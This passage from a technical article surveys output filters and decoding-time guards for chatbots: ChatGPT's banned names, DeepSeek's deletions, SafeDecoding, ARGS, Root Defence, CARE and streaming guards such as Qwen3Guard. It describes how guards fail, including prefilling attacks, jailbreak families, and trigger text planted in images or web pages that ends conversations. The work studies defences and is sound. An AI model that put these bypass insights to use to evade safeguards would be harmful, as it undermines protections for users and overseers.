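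Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* objected that Ars Technica did not really know why these names were on the list. Benj Edwards, who wrote the Ars Technica article, replied in the comments that OpenAI had read his reporting and never disputed it. His explanation, that the filter exists to stop ChatGPT from making false claims about people, fits the cases of Hood and Turley well. Scorza's case seems to involve privacy law instead, and the explanations for Zittrain and Faber are only guesses.

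A complaint by the privacy group noyb suggests why OpenAI might have used such a crude tool. ChatGPT kept giving the wrong birthday for a man, who asked OpenAI to correct or erase it. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it*, OpenAI said it could not correct the data, and could block prompts containing his name only by blocking all information about him. A language model has no entry for a person that someone could edit, so filtering the name is much easier than correcting the model.

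### What set off the block

The names had no effect in OpenAI's API, which other companies use to build their own products, or in its test site for developers. Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about language models, also noted that the problem was limited to the consumer ChatGPT apps. If the model itself had learned to avoid these names, the API would probably have behaved the same way. A separate filter in the app is therefore the likelier explanation, and Ars Technica reached the same conclusion.

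The filter must have checked ChatGPT's output. 404 Media reported that the chat ended even when a user typed "David Mayer" backwards and asked ChatGPT to read it from right to left. A filter that searched the prompt for the name would not have found it. Typing the name normally also ended the chat, but this doesn't prove that a second filter checked prompts, because ChatGPT may have repeated the name in its answer.

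The simplest mechanism that fits these reports is a short list of names, which the software compares with the answer as the model writes it. When a name matches, the software stops the model, clears the answer and ends the chat. Nobody outside OpenAI has established whether the comparison ran on its servers or in the app, or how names got onto the list. OpenAI said that a tool had flagged Mayer's name, which suggests that people did not choose every name.

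Masking the name, as MemFree does with copied text, might have led the model to write "Brian Hoode" and repeat the bribery claim. Ending the answer avoids this, but the user also loses the rest of it.

### The answers DeepSeek took back

DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and its app soon topped Apple's download chart. When asked about the history of Tiananmen Square, the app began to describe the massacre, then replaced its answer with "Sorry, that's beyond my current scope. Let's talk about something else." Fortune (2025) found that the app did the same with a question about the Uyghurs, a Muslim minority in China, deleting its answer after writing several paragraphs. In DW's test, the app deleted its answer seconds after giving it.

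NBC News' *On DeepSeek, you can watch AI navigate censorship in real time* found that DeepSeek might withdraw its answer to a question one time and leave it up another time.

*Controlling information in the age of AI*, a report on Chinese chatbots, describes asking DeepSeek for a list of Chinese Nobel laureates. Several names appeared, but the whole list vanished as soon as the app began to write "Liu", for the dissident Liu Xiaobo. This looks like a string match, though the surname alone can hardly have been the trigger, since it is one of the most common in China. The server may have found the full name before the app finished displaying it. A classifier that rereads the answer every few words could also have produced this effect.

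Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*. In March 2025, they tested DeepSeek and four other Chinese chatbots with 80 potentially sensitive questions, each written in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. They asked each chatbot every version five times, for a total of 6,000 tests. A script typed the questions into each website as a person would, while the researchers intercepted and decrypted the traffic between the browser and the server. This let them see text that the server had sent but the website had removed or never displayed.

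The five services tested blocked content at three points: when the user sends a question, while the model is answering, and during the web search that some answers rely on. DeepSeek and three of the others blocked the same questions at the first point almost every time. Blocking during the answer was much less consistent. Sometimes a nearly complete answer reached the user's computer before an error message replaced it.

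An output check that isn't random could still produce this inconsistency. The model samples its words, so its answers to the same question vary, and only some may contain something the check responds to. Sampling would not affect a check on the question, which receives the same text every time.

The study confirms that these services had filters outside their models, but not what DeepSeek's filter checked for. The filter could have used a list of phrases, a classifier or both. The study tested DeepSeek's V3 model with web search turned on, whereas the January reports were mostly about R1. The same filter probably covered both models, since the behaviour on the screen was the same.

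Ablove and colleagues attribute the extra filters to Chinese law, which forbids AI services from generating certain content. Training alone doesn't prevent such content reliably enough for a company that the government could shut down.

### Matching a string and checking after display

The two filters looked much alike on the screen because both removed text that the user had started to read. ChatGPT hardly needed to do this, because a program can compare each new word with a list of six names almost instantly and stop the answer before the name appears, and the words before the name are usually harmless. String matching is also predictable, because the names stopped ChatGPT in any context, but it does not check what the answer says about the person.

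A filter that checks text after it appears on the screen can assess whole sentences or the complete answer, which it needs to do if the problem lies in the meaning. But the user may read or screenshot the text first, as in Amazon Bedrock's asynchronous mode. DeepSeek's deletions also drew attention to the subjects they were supposed to suppress, and users shared examples on social media. If an answer contained instructions that could help someone build a weapon, deleting it after a few seconds would be close to useless, so a filter would have to check the text before releasing it.

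### What a downloaded model leaves behind

A filter in the app does not affect copies of the model that run outside it. DeepSeek published R1's weights, the numbers produced by training that are needed to run the model. Anyone who downloads them gets the model without the software that deletes answers on DeepSeek's website. NBC News reported that DeepSeek did not appear to censor answers in the same way when people ran it on their own computers.

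The downloaded model still censors some answers because some of the censorship is in its weights. *R1dacted* (2025) collected 10,030 prompts that R1 tended to censor and gave them to V3, an earlier DeepSeek model that contributed to R1's training. V3 avoided the question with stock praise of China on 1,296 prompts and refused 48 outright, so it censored only 13.4% of the prompts that R1 tended to censor. Fortune found far less consistent censorship in small "distillations" of R1, but these are separate models trained on R1's output, so they reveal little about R1 itself.

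A model's trained behaviour comes with its weights, but people who have the weights can change it. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes independent groups that altered R1 to answer political questions, with little loss on standard benchmarks. Many people will welcome this when the filter suppresses history, but the technical position is the same when it blocks help with weapons. A company that offers an open-weight model to the public has to add its own guard, and a person who wants the harmful output will not add one.

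A filter in one of a company's products can also be missing from its others. In 2024, OpenAI's name filter ran in ChatGPT but not in the API, so another company's chatbot could use OpenAI's models to write about Brian Hood. If the model still produced the bribery claim, the filter blocked it only for people who used ChatGPT itself.

### Shared names and planted text

A filter that matches a name affects everyone who has that name. Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher who wants help sorting a class list that includes a pupil called David Mayer. Name matching outside ChatGPT had already harmed one David Mayer, a theatre historian in Manchester, because a Chechen rebel on a terrorism watch list had used his name as an alias. According to The New York Times, the mix-up disrupted his travel, froze payments and blocked his academic correspondence until he died in 2023, aged 94. OpenAI would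 not say whether ChatGPT's block was related to him.

When a blocked name is common, almost every block is a false positive, and an exact match has no threshold to adjust. The filter would also miss a false story that identified Hood by his office and town rather than by name. When people guessed that the blocked Mayer was David Mayer de Rothschild, The Wall Street Journal pointed out that ChatGPT would discuss "David de Rothschild".

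The filter also let strangers interrupt a conversation. Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, showed that an image of a maths equation could stop ChatGPT if it contained "David Mayer" in barely legible letters. The user would see an error without knowing why. Ars Technica pointed out that website owners could add a blocked name to a page to keep ChatGPT from processing it, and expected its own article to cause trouble for ChatGPT's search feature for the same reason. Any guard that ends a conversation can be abused this way if other people can get the model to repeat the trigger. A list of exact names makes this especially easy because the trigger is short, works every time and has no harmful content that another filter might catch.

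### Testing a model or testing a service

App-level filters also complicate safety tests, because results for the same model can depend on how the tester reaches it. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* introduced a Safety Index on December 1, 2026, which combines five sets of tests. The score is a weighted average of the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and the share of harmless ones that it answers, with more weight on refusals.

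Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models by sending requests to their makers' own endpoints. It runs open-weight models locally, without safety classifiers. An open-weight model's score therefore reflects only its training, while a proprietary model's score can also reflect its maker's filters.

Suppose two companies use identical models that refuse 80 of 100 harmful requests. One keeps its model private and adds a filter that stops 15 of the other 20, so its refusal rate is 95%. The other publishes its weights and gets 80%, even if its own app has the same filter. (The filter could also cost the first company some points by blocking harmless requests.)

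This method is sensible for testing what a determined person could get from each model, which is what Artificial Analysis says it wants to simulate. That person can run an open model without its filter but cannot remove a filter from someone else's server. However, the scores are a poor guide to which company trained its model better, or to how safe an open model is in a product with a good guard. They can also miss filters that exist only in a consumer app. For example, a test through OpenAI's API in 2024 would not have found ChatGPT's name block.

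Some APIs report why they refused a request, which helps to separate the filter from the model. In May 2026, *RefusalBench* gave 19 leading models the same prompts about biological research and found strict refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6%. Of the strict refusals from Anthropic's models, 99.8% carried the same safety-policy code, and *RefusalBench* attributes the high refusal rate to the route it used to access the models rather than to their weights. But the code doesn't show whether the models would have refused many of the same prompts without the filter. Testing that requires running them with the filter off, which only the company can do when the weights are private.

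## Rescaling probabilities towards refusal: SafeDecoding and CARE

The filters in ChatGPT and DeepSeek ended or deleted an answer. A guard can also make the model write a refusal, by raising the probability of the words that open one. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) built such a guard, *SafeDecoding*, against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce what its safeguards should block. They had noticed that when a jailbreak works, words such as "Sorry" are still among the model's most likely first tokens, but "Sure" has a much higher probability.

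### A second model that refuses

SafeDecoding needs a copy of the model that refuses more readily than the original. To make one, the researchers collected 36 harmful requests, had the original model respond to each twice, and used GPT-4 to pick out the clear refusals. They then fine-tuned the copy on these refusals, which took less than a minute. Refusals written by another model might have shifted the copy towards different words, and the method only works if the original's and the copy's lists of likely tokens overlap.

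When a request arrives, both models compute probabilities for the next token. The software then

1. takes the k likeliest tokens from each model, with k just large enough for the two lists to share at least five tokens;
2. discards every token that is not on both lists;
3. gives each remaining token the value p_new = p + α(p_safe − p), where p is its probability in the original model and p_safe its probability in the safe one;
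4. divides these values by their sum, so that they add up to 1;
5. picks a token.

It does this only for the first two tokens of the answer, and then the original model continues alone. In the main tests, α was 3 and the software always picked the token with the highest value.

Suppose three tokens remain, "Sure", "Sorry" and "The", and α is 1.5. The original model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the safe model gives them 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. "Sure" gets a new value of 0.6 + 1.5 × (0.3 − 0.6) = 0.15. "Sorry" gets 0.2 + 1.5 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.65, and "The" stays at 0.2 because both models give it the same probability. These values already add up to 1, so step 4 doesn't change them, and the answer is now most likely to open with "Sorry".

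With α at 0, the formula returns the original model's probabilities, and with α at 1, it returns the safe model's. Above 1, it moves each value past the safe model's probability, in the same direction. At the published setting of 3, the three values in the example become −0.3, 1.1 and 0.2. The first can't be a probability because it is negative. The formula gives a negative value for any token to which the safe model assigns less than two thirds of its original probability.

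Xu and colleagues normalise the values but give no rule for negative ones. This doesn't matter in their main tests, which always pick the token with the highest value, but random sampling needs a rule. The obvious one is to set negative values to zero before normalising, which would give "Sorry" a probability of 0.85 and "The" 0.15, and would in effect mask "Sure".

A high α also lets the safe model change the answer even when it gives refusal a fairly low probability. Suppose the original model opens with "Sure" 90% of the time and "Sorry" the other 10%. With α at 3, "Sorry" becomes the more likely opening once the safe model gives it more than about 23%. This is useful against a jailbreak, but the safe model could easily give "Sorry" that much probability for a harmless question that merely sounds dangerous.

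### The original tests

The main tests used six kinds of jailbreak on both Vicuna-7B, which has weak safety training, and Llama 2 7B Chat, which refuses much more often. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

| Attack | Vicuna | Vicuna with SafeDecoding | Llama 2 | Llama 2 with SafeDecoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG (adds a string found by computer search) | 100% | 4% | 32% | 0% |
| AutoDAN (evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm) | 88% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
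| PAIR (has a second model revise the prompt) | 88% | 4% | 18% | 4% |
| SAP30 (a set of partly machine-written prompts) | 83% | 9% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepInception (a ready-made template) | 100% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Template (a collection of templates from the web) | 40% | 5% | 0% | 0% |

SafeDecoding made ordinary answers slightly worse. On MT-Bench, which grades answers to a range of tasks on a scale of 1 to 10, Vicuna's score fell from 6.70 to 6.63 and Llama 2's from 6.38 to 6.07. The time per token rose by 7% for Vicuna and 3% for Llama 2. The safe copy of Vicuna scored only 3.46 on its own, because it refused many harmless requests. It also let through 18% of PAIR attacks, compared with 4% for the combination, probably because the combination pushes further towards refusal than the safe model itself.

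The success rates come from a crude test that counted an attack as a failure if the answer contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", even if the model then went on to help. The researchers therefore also had GPT-4 rate each answer's harmfulness from 1 to 5. The two measures agree well for Vicuna but not for Guanaco, another model the researchers tested. With SafeDecoding on Guanaco, DeepInception succeeded 2% of the time by the phrase count, but its answers still had an average harm rating of 2.54.

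SafeDecoding's weakest results were for Dolphin, a version of Llama 2 whose maker had removed its tendency to refuse. SafeDecoding cut the success rate of GCG from 96% to 24%, but DeepInception still succeeded every time, and the average harm rating of the model's answers to it rose from 3.04 to 3.60. SafeDecoding amplifies refusals that are already likely, so it has less effect on a model that rarely gives refusals much probability.

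### What newer tests found

Vicuna and Llama 2 date from 2023, and SafeDecoding does much worse in later tests on newer models. Researchers promoting rival methods ran most of these tests, so they had little reason to tune SafeDecoding well.

*Root Defence Strategies* (Zeng, Shang and colleagues, 2024) tested SafeDecoding on Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B, using plainly harmful requests instead of jailbreaks. SafeDecoding reduced the already small share of these requests that the models answered, from 2% to zero for Llama 3 and from 6% to zero for Qwen2. But on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to steal a car in a video game, refusals rose from 12% to 64% for Llama 3 and from 12% to 60% for Qwen2. On another set of harmless questions, the two models refused only 2% and 3%, so the unnecessary refusals were concentrated on sensitive topics. They would hardly show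 up on MT-Bench, which consists of ordinary tasks.

Zeng and colleagues also measured a larger slowdown than the original paper reported, with Vicuna-7B slowing from 42 to 32 tokens per second. This may be partly because refusals are short, so the extra work on the first two tokens is a larger share of the total.

SafeDecoding gave weak protection against newer jailbreaks. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing*, ran seven attacks on two models and used a separate classifier to judge the answers. SafeDecoding raised the share of safe answers from 31.0% to 32.7% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 12.3% to 19.3% for Mistral-7B. The Qwen average combines small gains with one large loss, as the success rate of an attack called IFSJ rose from 6% to 33%. Overall answer quality fell by only about 1%, though Mistral's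 accuracy on maths problems dropped from 49% to 42%.

The effectiveness of related methods also varies a good deal between models. ROSE, for instance, compares the model's predictions with those it makes under a deliberately bad instruction, and favours tokens that the bad instruction makes less likely. Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *TERM* that ROSE raised the share of jailbreaks resisted from 38% to 80% on Llama 3.1, but only from 41% to 45% on Qwen2.5. Developers can't assume that a result on one model will hold for another, even with the same method and attacks.

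### Guarding only the opening

Xu and colleagues adjust only two tokens because adjusting every token would be slower and would make the model too cautious. They also cite earlier work showing that an attacker usually only has to get the model to begin with a "yes". If the model begins with "Sorry", it will usually finish the refusal without further adjustment.

This works because safety training mostly affects how an answer begins. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) calls such training shallow and traces several kinds of attack to this shallowness. In a prefilling attack, for example, the attacker writes the first few words of the model's answer, and the model continues from there. According to *ShallowDefend* (2026), the effect of safety training in current models is still concentrated in the first few tokens.

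SafeDecoding therefore strengthens only the start of the answer, where training already has the most effect. If an attacker supplies the opening, the two adjusted tokens come after it. The safe model might not refuse at that point, since it learned only from examples that refuse at the start. SafeDecoding also does nothing about an answer that begins as a harmless story and turns into harmful instructions several paragraphs later. Changing α fixes neither problem, because the software has stopped comparing the two models by then.

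Sometimes the model opens with a refusal and then helps anyway. Xu and colleagues report this in 31 of 250 responses and call it rare, but about one in eight is a lot for a guard that works only if the model keeps refusing.

### Adjusting every token: ARGS and Root Defence

The alternative is to go on steering until the answer ends. ARGS, which Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, introduced as a general way to make answers more helpful and less harmful, does this with a reward model. This is a model trained on pairs of answers to predict which one people prefer. At each step, the software takes the k likeliest tokens, tries each one at the end of the text so far, and computes

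score = model's output for the token + w × reward for the text with that token added.

The weight w sets how much the reward counts. Suppose the model's outputs for "Sure" and "Sorry" are 2 and 1, the rewards are 0.2 and 1.2, and w is 1.5. "Sure" then scores 2.3 and "Sorry" scores 2.8, so the software picks "Sorry".

In the main test k was 10, so every token required ten evaluations by the reward model. ARGS raised the average reward by 19.56% compared with greedy decoding, but the same reward model steered and scored the answers, which makes the gain weaker evidence of improvement. GPT-4, as a separate judge, rated the ARGS answer at least as good in 64% of comparisons. If w is too large, the text becomes less coherent. Another weakness is that the reward model was trained on complete answers but has to score unfinished ones, in which a harmful answer and a good one may still look the same.

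Steering every token doesn't solve the problem of prefilled openings either. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, tested ARGS on Llama 3.1 8B with a newer reward model. Prefilling attacks succeeded 54.0% of the time without a guard and 43.1% with ARGS. Refusals of harmless XSTest questions also fell, from 6% to 4%. A simpler method, generating 64 complete answers and keeping the one with the highest reward, reduced the attacks' success rate to 34.3%. ARGS can choose only among the model's ten most likely next tokens, and after a harmful opening all ten may continue the harmful answer.

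Zeng and colleagues' Root Defence replaces the reward model with a probe trained on the model's internal activations for 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. At each step, the probe scores each of the most likely tokens, and the software chooses the one rated least harmful. A single score is unreliable because the scores of harmful and harmless tokens overlap, but for harmful requests the safer tokens tend to score better, and these small advantages add up over many steps.

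To score a candidate properly, the software would have to run the whole model once for each one. On Vicuna-7B, this cut the speed from 42 tokens per second to 21. Zeng and colleagues therefore added a small network that predicts what the activations would be. With it, the model wrote 73 tokens per second, faster than with no guard at all, because the small network also takes over most of the work of generating text. (An unguarded model could use the same kind of shortcut, so the guard itself isn't free.)

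Vicuna-7B answered 42.3% of harmful requests without a guard, 7.0% with SafeDecoding and 5.3% with Root Defence. It refused 4% of the harmless questions in XSTest without a guard, 64% with SafeDecoding and none with Root Defence. Root Defence can also correct an answer that has started badly. When asked for the best way of stealing a car, the model began "The best way of stealing a car is" and continued "not advisable". But choosing tokens by safety alone can make an answer less coherent. This one went on to recommend "alternative ways to access a car without permission", such as renting one. Root Defence also can't produce a safe answer if none of the most likely tokens leads to one.

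### CARE: detect, roll back, write again

SafeDecoding, ARGS and Root Defence change how the model answers every request, including harmless ones. *CARE* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) argues that a guard should leave the text alone until it finds something wrong.

They first measured how much constant adjustment can reduce answer quality. At every token, they subtracted the logits of an "uncensored" version of Qwen2.5-7B, multiplied by a strength α, from those of the original model. This method, called contrastive decoding, pushes the model away from a bad example, whereas SafeDecoding pushes it towards a good one. As α rose from 0 to 1, the share of harmful answers fell from 12.3% to 6.6%, but the quality score of answers that had needed no correction fell from 64.5 to almost zero.

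The formula probably explains much of this collapse. Both models have learned grammar and spelling, and at α = 1 the subtraction cancels whatever they agree on. SafeDecoding's formula, by contrast, leaves a token's probability unchanged where its two models agree. ARGS also kept most of the quality when Hu and colleagues applied it to every token. The collapse is therefore good evidence against strong contrastive decoding, but weaker evidence against adjusting every token.

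CARE holds back the most recent 40 tokens in a buffer, so the user always sees the text with a delay. The steps are as follows:

1. After every 20 new tokens, a guard model reads the request and the whole answer so far, including the buffer.
2. If it judges the answer safe, the model continues, and the oldest tokens in the buffer move to the user's screen.
3. If it judges the answer unsafe, the software deletes the buffer and returns the model to its state 40 tokens earlier. This is the rollback.
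4. The software fills the buffer again, this time with some kind of intervention, and the guard model checks the new text.
5. If the text is still unsafe, the software tries again, up to five times.

The intervention can be contrastive decoding or ARGS, applied only to the 40 replacement tokens. Hu and colleagues also propose a new intervention called introspection. The software shows the model the request and its own unsafe answer, and asks for a brief self-criticism that begins "...oh I'm sorry, I just realized". It puts this criticism at the start of the emptied buffer, and the model continues from there. Because the criticism stays in the answer, the next tokens follow an apology instead of the harmful text.

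In one example, a user asks how to make a walkway slippery. The model starts to answer, breaks off with the apology, and then suggests ways to make a walkway safer. The user doesn't see the deleted text but does see the apology in the middle of the answer, although Hu and colleagues describe the process as invisible to the user. In another example, the model apologises three times.

The tests used BeaverTails, a benchmark of potentially harmful requests. A judge model graded quality by comparing each answer with one from GPT-4o. The wait is the average number of tokens the user waits for, at the start and after rollbacks.

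| Method | Harmful answers | Quality (out of 100) | Wait (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive decoding on every token | 6.6% | 0.01 | not reported |
| ARGS on every token | 11.6% | 53.1 | not reported |
| Rollback, then an ordinary second try | 10.1% | 58.3 | 66 |
| Rollback, then contrastive decoding | 4.6% | 49.6 | 58 |
| Rollback, then ARGS | 6.6% | 56.2 | 61 |
| Rollback, then introspection | 4.5% | 56.0 | 57 |

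Rollback alone achieves little because the model often writes something similar again, as with the retries that MemFree was designed to avoid. Introspection does about as well on safety as the strongest contrastive decoding and preserves more of the response quality. Much of its effect comes from the opening phrase. Inserting only "...oh I'm sorry, I just realized", without asking the model for any criticism, reduced harmful answers to 6.1%.

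The size of the buffer matters more than the number of attempts. In a separate test, adding retries with a small buffer reduced the rate of harmful answers to no lower than about 4.5%, while larger buffers reduced it to about 1%, with an average wait of around 120 tokens. A larger buffer lets the software return to a point before the answer went wrong. With a small buffer, the start of the harmful text may already be on the user's screen, and every retry has to continue from it.

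The harm figures have a serious weakness because the guard model inside CARE also judged the answers in the test. If it didn't detect a harmful answer, CARE left the answer alone and the test counted it as safe. The results therefore measure how well CARE repairs the harm its guard detects, but not how much harm the guard misses. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a jailbreak that gets past the guard model would disable the whole mechanism.

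CARE also stops retrying after five failed attempts and lets the model continue. Since the guard and the judge were the same model, the guard had probably already flagged many of the remaining 4.5% of harmful answers. Hu and colleagues suggest refusing in such cases, which seems clearly better when the request is dangerous. Guards that refuse as soon as they flag an answer also avoid the extra computation of retrying.

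Checking while the model writes seems worthwhile. Zhao and colleagues' own method tests at random points whether the model would describe its answer so far as illegal and unethical. Against one strong attack on Qwen2.5, a single check at the end produced a safe outcome 28.8% of the time, and checks at 5% of the tokens raised this to 93.1%. The signal was strongest just after the harmful text and faded as the answer went on, so a guard that checks only the first two tokens would usually run too early to detect it.

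### Who can use these methods

Like other guards that change token probabilities, SafeDecoding, ARGS and Root Defence need access to the logits, so a company that accesses someone else's model through an API usually can't use these guards. Root Defence also needs the model's internal activations, which are even harder to get through an API.

SafeDecoding's two models have to share a vocabulary, as in the basic version of Anchored Decoding, but one safe model can serve several related models. Xu and colleagues trained a safe model on Vicuna that protected Llama 2 and Guanaco about as well as safe copies of those two models did.

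CARE with introspection doesn't need the logits, because its guard model takes text as input and its correction is text. It still has to hold back the answer and restart the model from an earlier point. An outside developer could imitate this if the API can continue a partial answer, but the same feature makes prefilling attacks possible.

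## Stopping an answer midway: Qwen3Guard and other streaming guards

CARE needs a guard model that can detect a problem in an unfinished answer. Most guard models were trained on complete answers, and using one on a growing text is wasteful because it must reprocess the whole text at each check. Checking a 1,000-token answer every 32 tokens means processing about 17,000 tokens. A streaming guard scores the answer as it arrives and keeps its earlier computations, so it processes each token only once.

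Later papers on streaming guards usually compare their results with Qwen3Guard, which Alibaba's Qwen team released in 2025. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes two versions, each available with 0.6, 4 or 8 billion parameters. The whole-answer version reads a finished text and writes its verdict in words. The streaming version is a language model with two small classifiers attached to its last layer, one for the user's request and one for the answer. It runs alongside the chatbot's model and receives every token that model writes. For each token, the answer classifier computes the probabilities of three labels from the conversation so far.

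### Three labels and two modes

"Unsafe" text is harmful in most situations, "safe" text is harmless in most situations, and "controversial" text can be either, depending on the context or on whose rules apply. The guard treats controversial text as unsafe in strict mode and as safe in loose mode. It flags an answer only after two suspect tokens in a row, so that a single stray score doesn't trigger a flag.

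The Qwen3Guard team labelled training texts "controversial" when a stricter and a more lenient model disagreed about them, instead of defining every such case. It split the training data in half and trained one such pair of models on each half, changing the mix of safe and unsafe examples to make one model stricter than the other. Each pair then labelled the half it had not been trained on. The label therefore marks texts near the boundary between safe and unsafe rather than a separate kind of harm.

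The two modes are useful because test sets follow different rules. Guard developers usually report F1, which combines precision P (the share of flags that are right) with recall R (the share of harmful texts that the guard flags):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 combines precision and recall into one score, so a guard with 90% precision and 78% recall has an F1 of 83.6 out of 100. The same guard can score well or poorly depending on whether its mode suits the test's rules. On user requests from ToxicChat, which has permissive rules, the largest whole-answer model had an F1 of 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On Aegis, which has stricter rules, it scored 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode.

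The streaming version also has to learn where in an answer the harm begins, but most training data has only one label for the whole answer. To find the starting point, the team had several language models continue each harmful answer from every token, and the whole-answer version judged the results. If at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial, another model judged whether the text so far was already unsafe. The first token to fail both checks became the boundary, and every token after it got the answer's label. Because models sometimes continue an innocent opening with something harmful, the second check keeps Qwen3Guard from learning to flag text that isn't harmful yet.

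### What streaming costs in accuracy

The table gives average F1 scores on answers, with the whole-answer version first and the streaming version second.

| Size | English | Chinese | Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 82.0 / 79.2 | 84.9 / 81.9 | 74.2 / 70.6 |
| 4 billion | 83.7 / 81.8 | 87.3 / 84.9 | 78.1 / 75.5 |
| 8 billion | 83.9 / 81.1 | 87.1 / 85.0 | 77.6 / 75.8 |

The Qwen team reports a loss of around two points, and the average loss in this table is about two and a half. These averages use whichever mode did better on each test set, which an operator can't do for real traffic. Using strict mode on all six English sets lowers the 8-billion-parameter model's average from 83.6 to 80.4.

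The team also tested how promptly the guard reacts. On 813 unsafe answers in which people had marked the first unsafe sentence, the guard first raised a flag within that sentence about 86% of the time. Answers that included the model's reasoning were harder because reasoning is long and loosely structured. The guard detected harm within the first 128 tokens of these answers in about 67% of cases.

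### How small errors add up

Errors add up over many checks, as they did for MemFree. Suppose a streaming guard wrongly flags one harmless token in 10,000, and that these errors are independent. The chance that it flags nothing in a harmless 1,000-token answer is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90.5%. A guard that stopped at the first flag would cut off about 9.5% of harmless answers of that length, and about 63% of harmless 10,000-token answers.

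The guard scores each token from almost the same text as the one before, so if a harmless answer about preventing overdoses looks dangerous at one token, it will probably still look dangerous at the next. Waiting for two flags in a row therefore prevents fewer false alarms than it would if errors were independent. With independent errors, it would reduce false alarms to about one in 100,000 answers of 1,000 tokens.

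When false flags come in runs, fewer answers contain one, but the two-token rule is less useful. At a rate of one false flag per 10,000 tokens, an answer of 1,000 tokens contains 0.1 false flags on average, however they are distributed. If they come in runs of 20, only 0.5% of answers contain any, compared with 9.5% if the flags are independent. But the two-token rule doesn't prevent any of these false alarms, because every run is longer than two tokens.

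Runs of flags can be much longer than that. *PGuard* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured them for a streaming guard that reads the internal activations of the model it protects. The simplest version judges each token from the current activations alone, and 60% to 69% of the texts it flagged had a run of at least 50 tokens with scores above 0.5. In a version that also uses moving averages of earlier activations, the share was about 93%. These figures cover all flagged texts, not only false alarms, but they suggest that requiring two or three flagged tokens in a row will do little to prevent a guard's more persistent false alarms.

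Averaging the scores over a window of tokens, as Anthropic's later probes do, has a similar effect to waiting. Suppose harmless tokens score 0.05, harmful ones score 0.9, and the guard acts when the average of the last ten scores reaches 0.5. A single mistaken score of 0.9 raises the average only to 0.135. But when the text turns harmful, the average doesn't reach 0.5 until the sixth harmful token.

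*From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Streaming Content Monitor, which stops an answer once it has flagged k tokens anywhere in it. As k rose from 1 to 10, precision rose from about 84% to 98%, while recall fell from about 99% to 91%. A fixed k becomes stricter as answers get longer. If errors were independent and occurred at the rate above, at least two false flags would appear in 0.5% of harmless answers of 1,000 tokens, but in 26% of those with 10,000.

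How a guard is trained can matter more than any of these rules. Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to judge complete answers, and it wrongly flagged 6.7% of the harmless ones. When they ran it on the unfinished answer after every token, that rose to 36.8%. They also trained a monitor from the same base model to judge unfinished text, and it wrongly flagged only 2.3%, even though it too checked every token. Much of the extra error therefore came from giving the classifier fragments unlike its training data, rather than from the number of checks.

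A streaming guard can raise fewer false alarms than one that waits for the whole answer. *PGuard* found that Qwen3Guard's streaming version flagged 1.9% of harmless answers from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, while its whole-answer version flagged 3.9%.

### Setting the threshold

Wang and Li object that Qwen3Guard's two modes force an operator to accept or block everything controversial. Their own guard, OpenGuardrails, has an adjustable threshold on the probability that its first token is "unsafe". (Its "low" setting is the strictest, because the name refers to the threshold.)

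They argue that Qwen3Guard can't work this way because it outputs its verdict as text, beginning with the word "Safety". That rules out using the first token, but software running the model could read the probabilities where the label appears. The streaming version already computes the label probabilities at every token. The model therefore isn't inherently limited to the two modes its developers chose.

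OpenGuardrails is also less suited to streaming. It needs a new run for every verdict, and 5% of runs take longer than about 275 milliseconds. A model writing 80 tokens per second produces 22 tokens in that time. That delay is fine for one check at the end of an answer but too long for checking every token.

PGuard sets a separate threshold for each of 29 categories of harm. The thresholds also differ between requests and answers, and between text and images. Its developers calibrated the thresholds on held-out data, and the values range from 10% to 99%. The guard flags a text when the score for any category reaches its threshold. The table shows some of the thresholds that three forms of the guard use for text answers from Qwen3-8B. The GRU is a small recurrent network that carries information forward from earlier tokens.

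| Category | Current token only | GRU | Moving averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous weapons | 55% | 79% | 34% |
| Drug crimes | 82% | 97% | 38% |
| Abuse and exploitation of minors | 72% | 85% | 49% |
| Unqualified legal advice | 56% | 10% | 10% |

Under the cost rule, the worst harms should have the lowest thresholds, but the GRU needs a score of 79% to act on weapons and only 10% to act on legal advice. This suggests that the calibration evened out differences between the scores without accounting for how bad each harm is. The guard isn't necessarily lax about weapons, because the scores may not be true probabilities and may run higher in some categories than in others. An operator who cares most about weapons would have to lower the weapons threshold.

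The thresholds also differ so much between the three forms that an operator who switches forms can't keep the old settings. Many thresholds are exactly 10%, which looks like the lowest value the calibration allowed, so lower ones might have worked better in some categories.

### Judging single tokens

A guard that judges individual tokens needs training data that marks the harmful ones, but it is hard to define which tokens are harmful. In "mix the powder with the oil", no single word is. Li and colleagues tried two automatic ways of finding harmful words and rejected both. They settled on a rule of thumb in which a language model labels each sentence, and every noun, verb and adjective in a harmful sentence counts as harmful. They used it to build FineHarm, a set of 29,000 requests and answers. About a third of the words in its harmful answers count as harmful, and they are spread fairly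 evenly through the answer.

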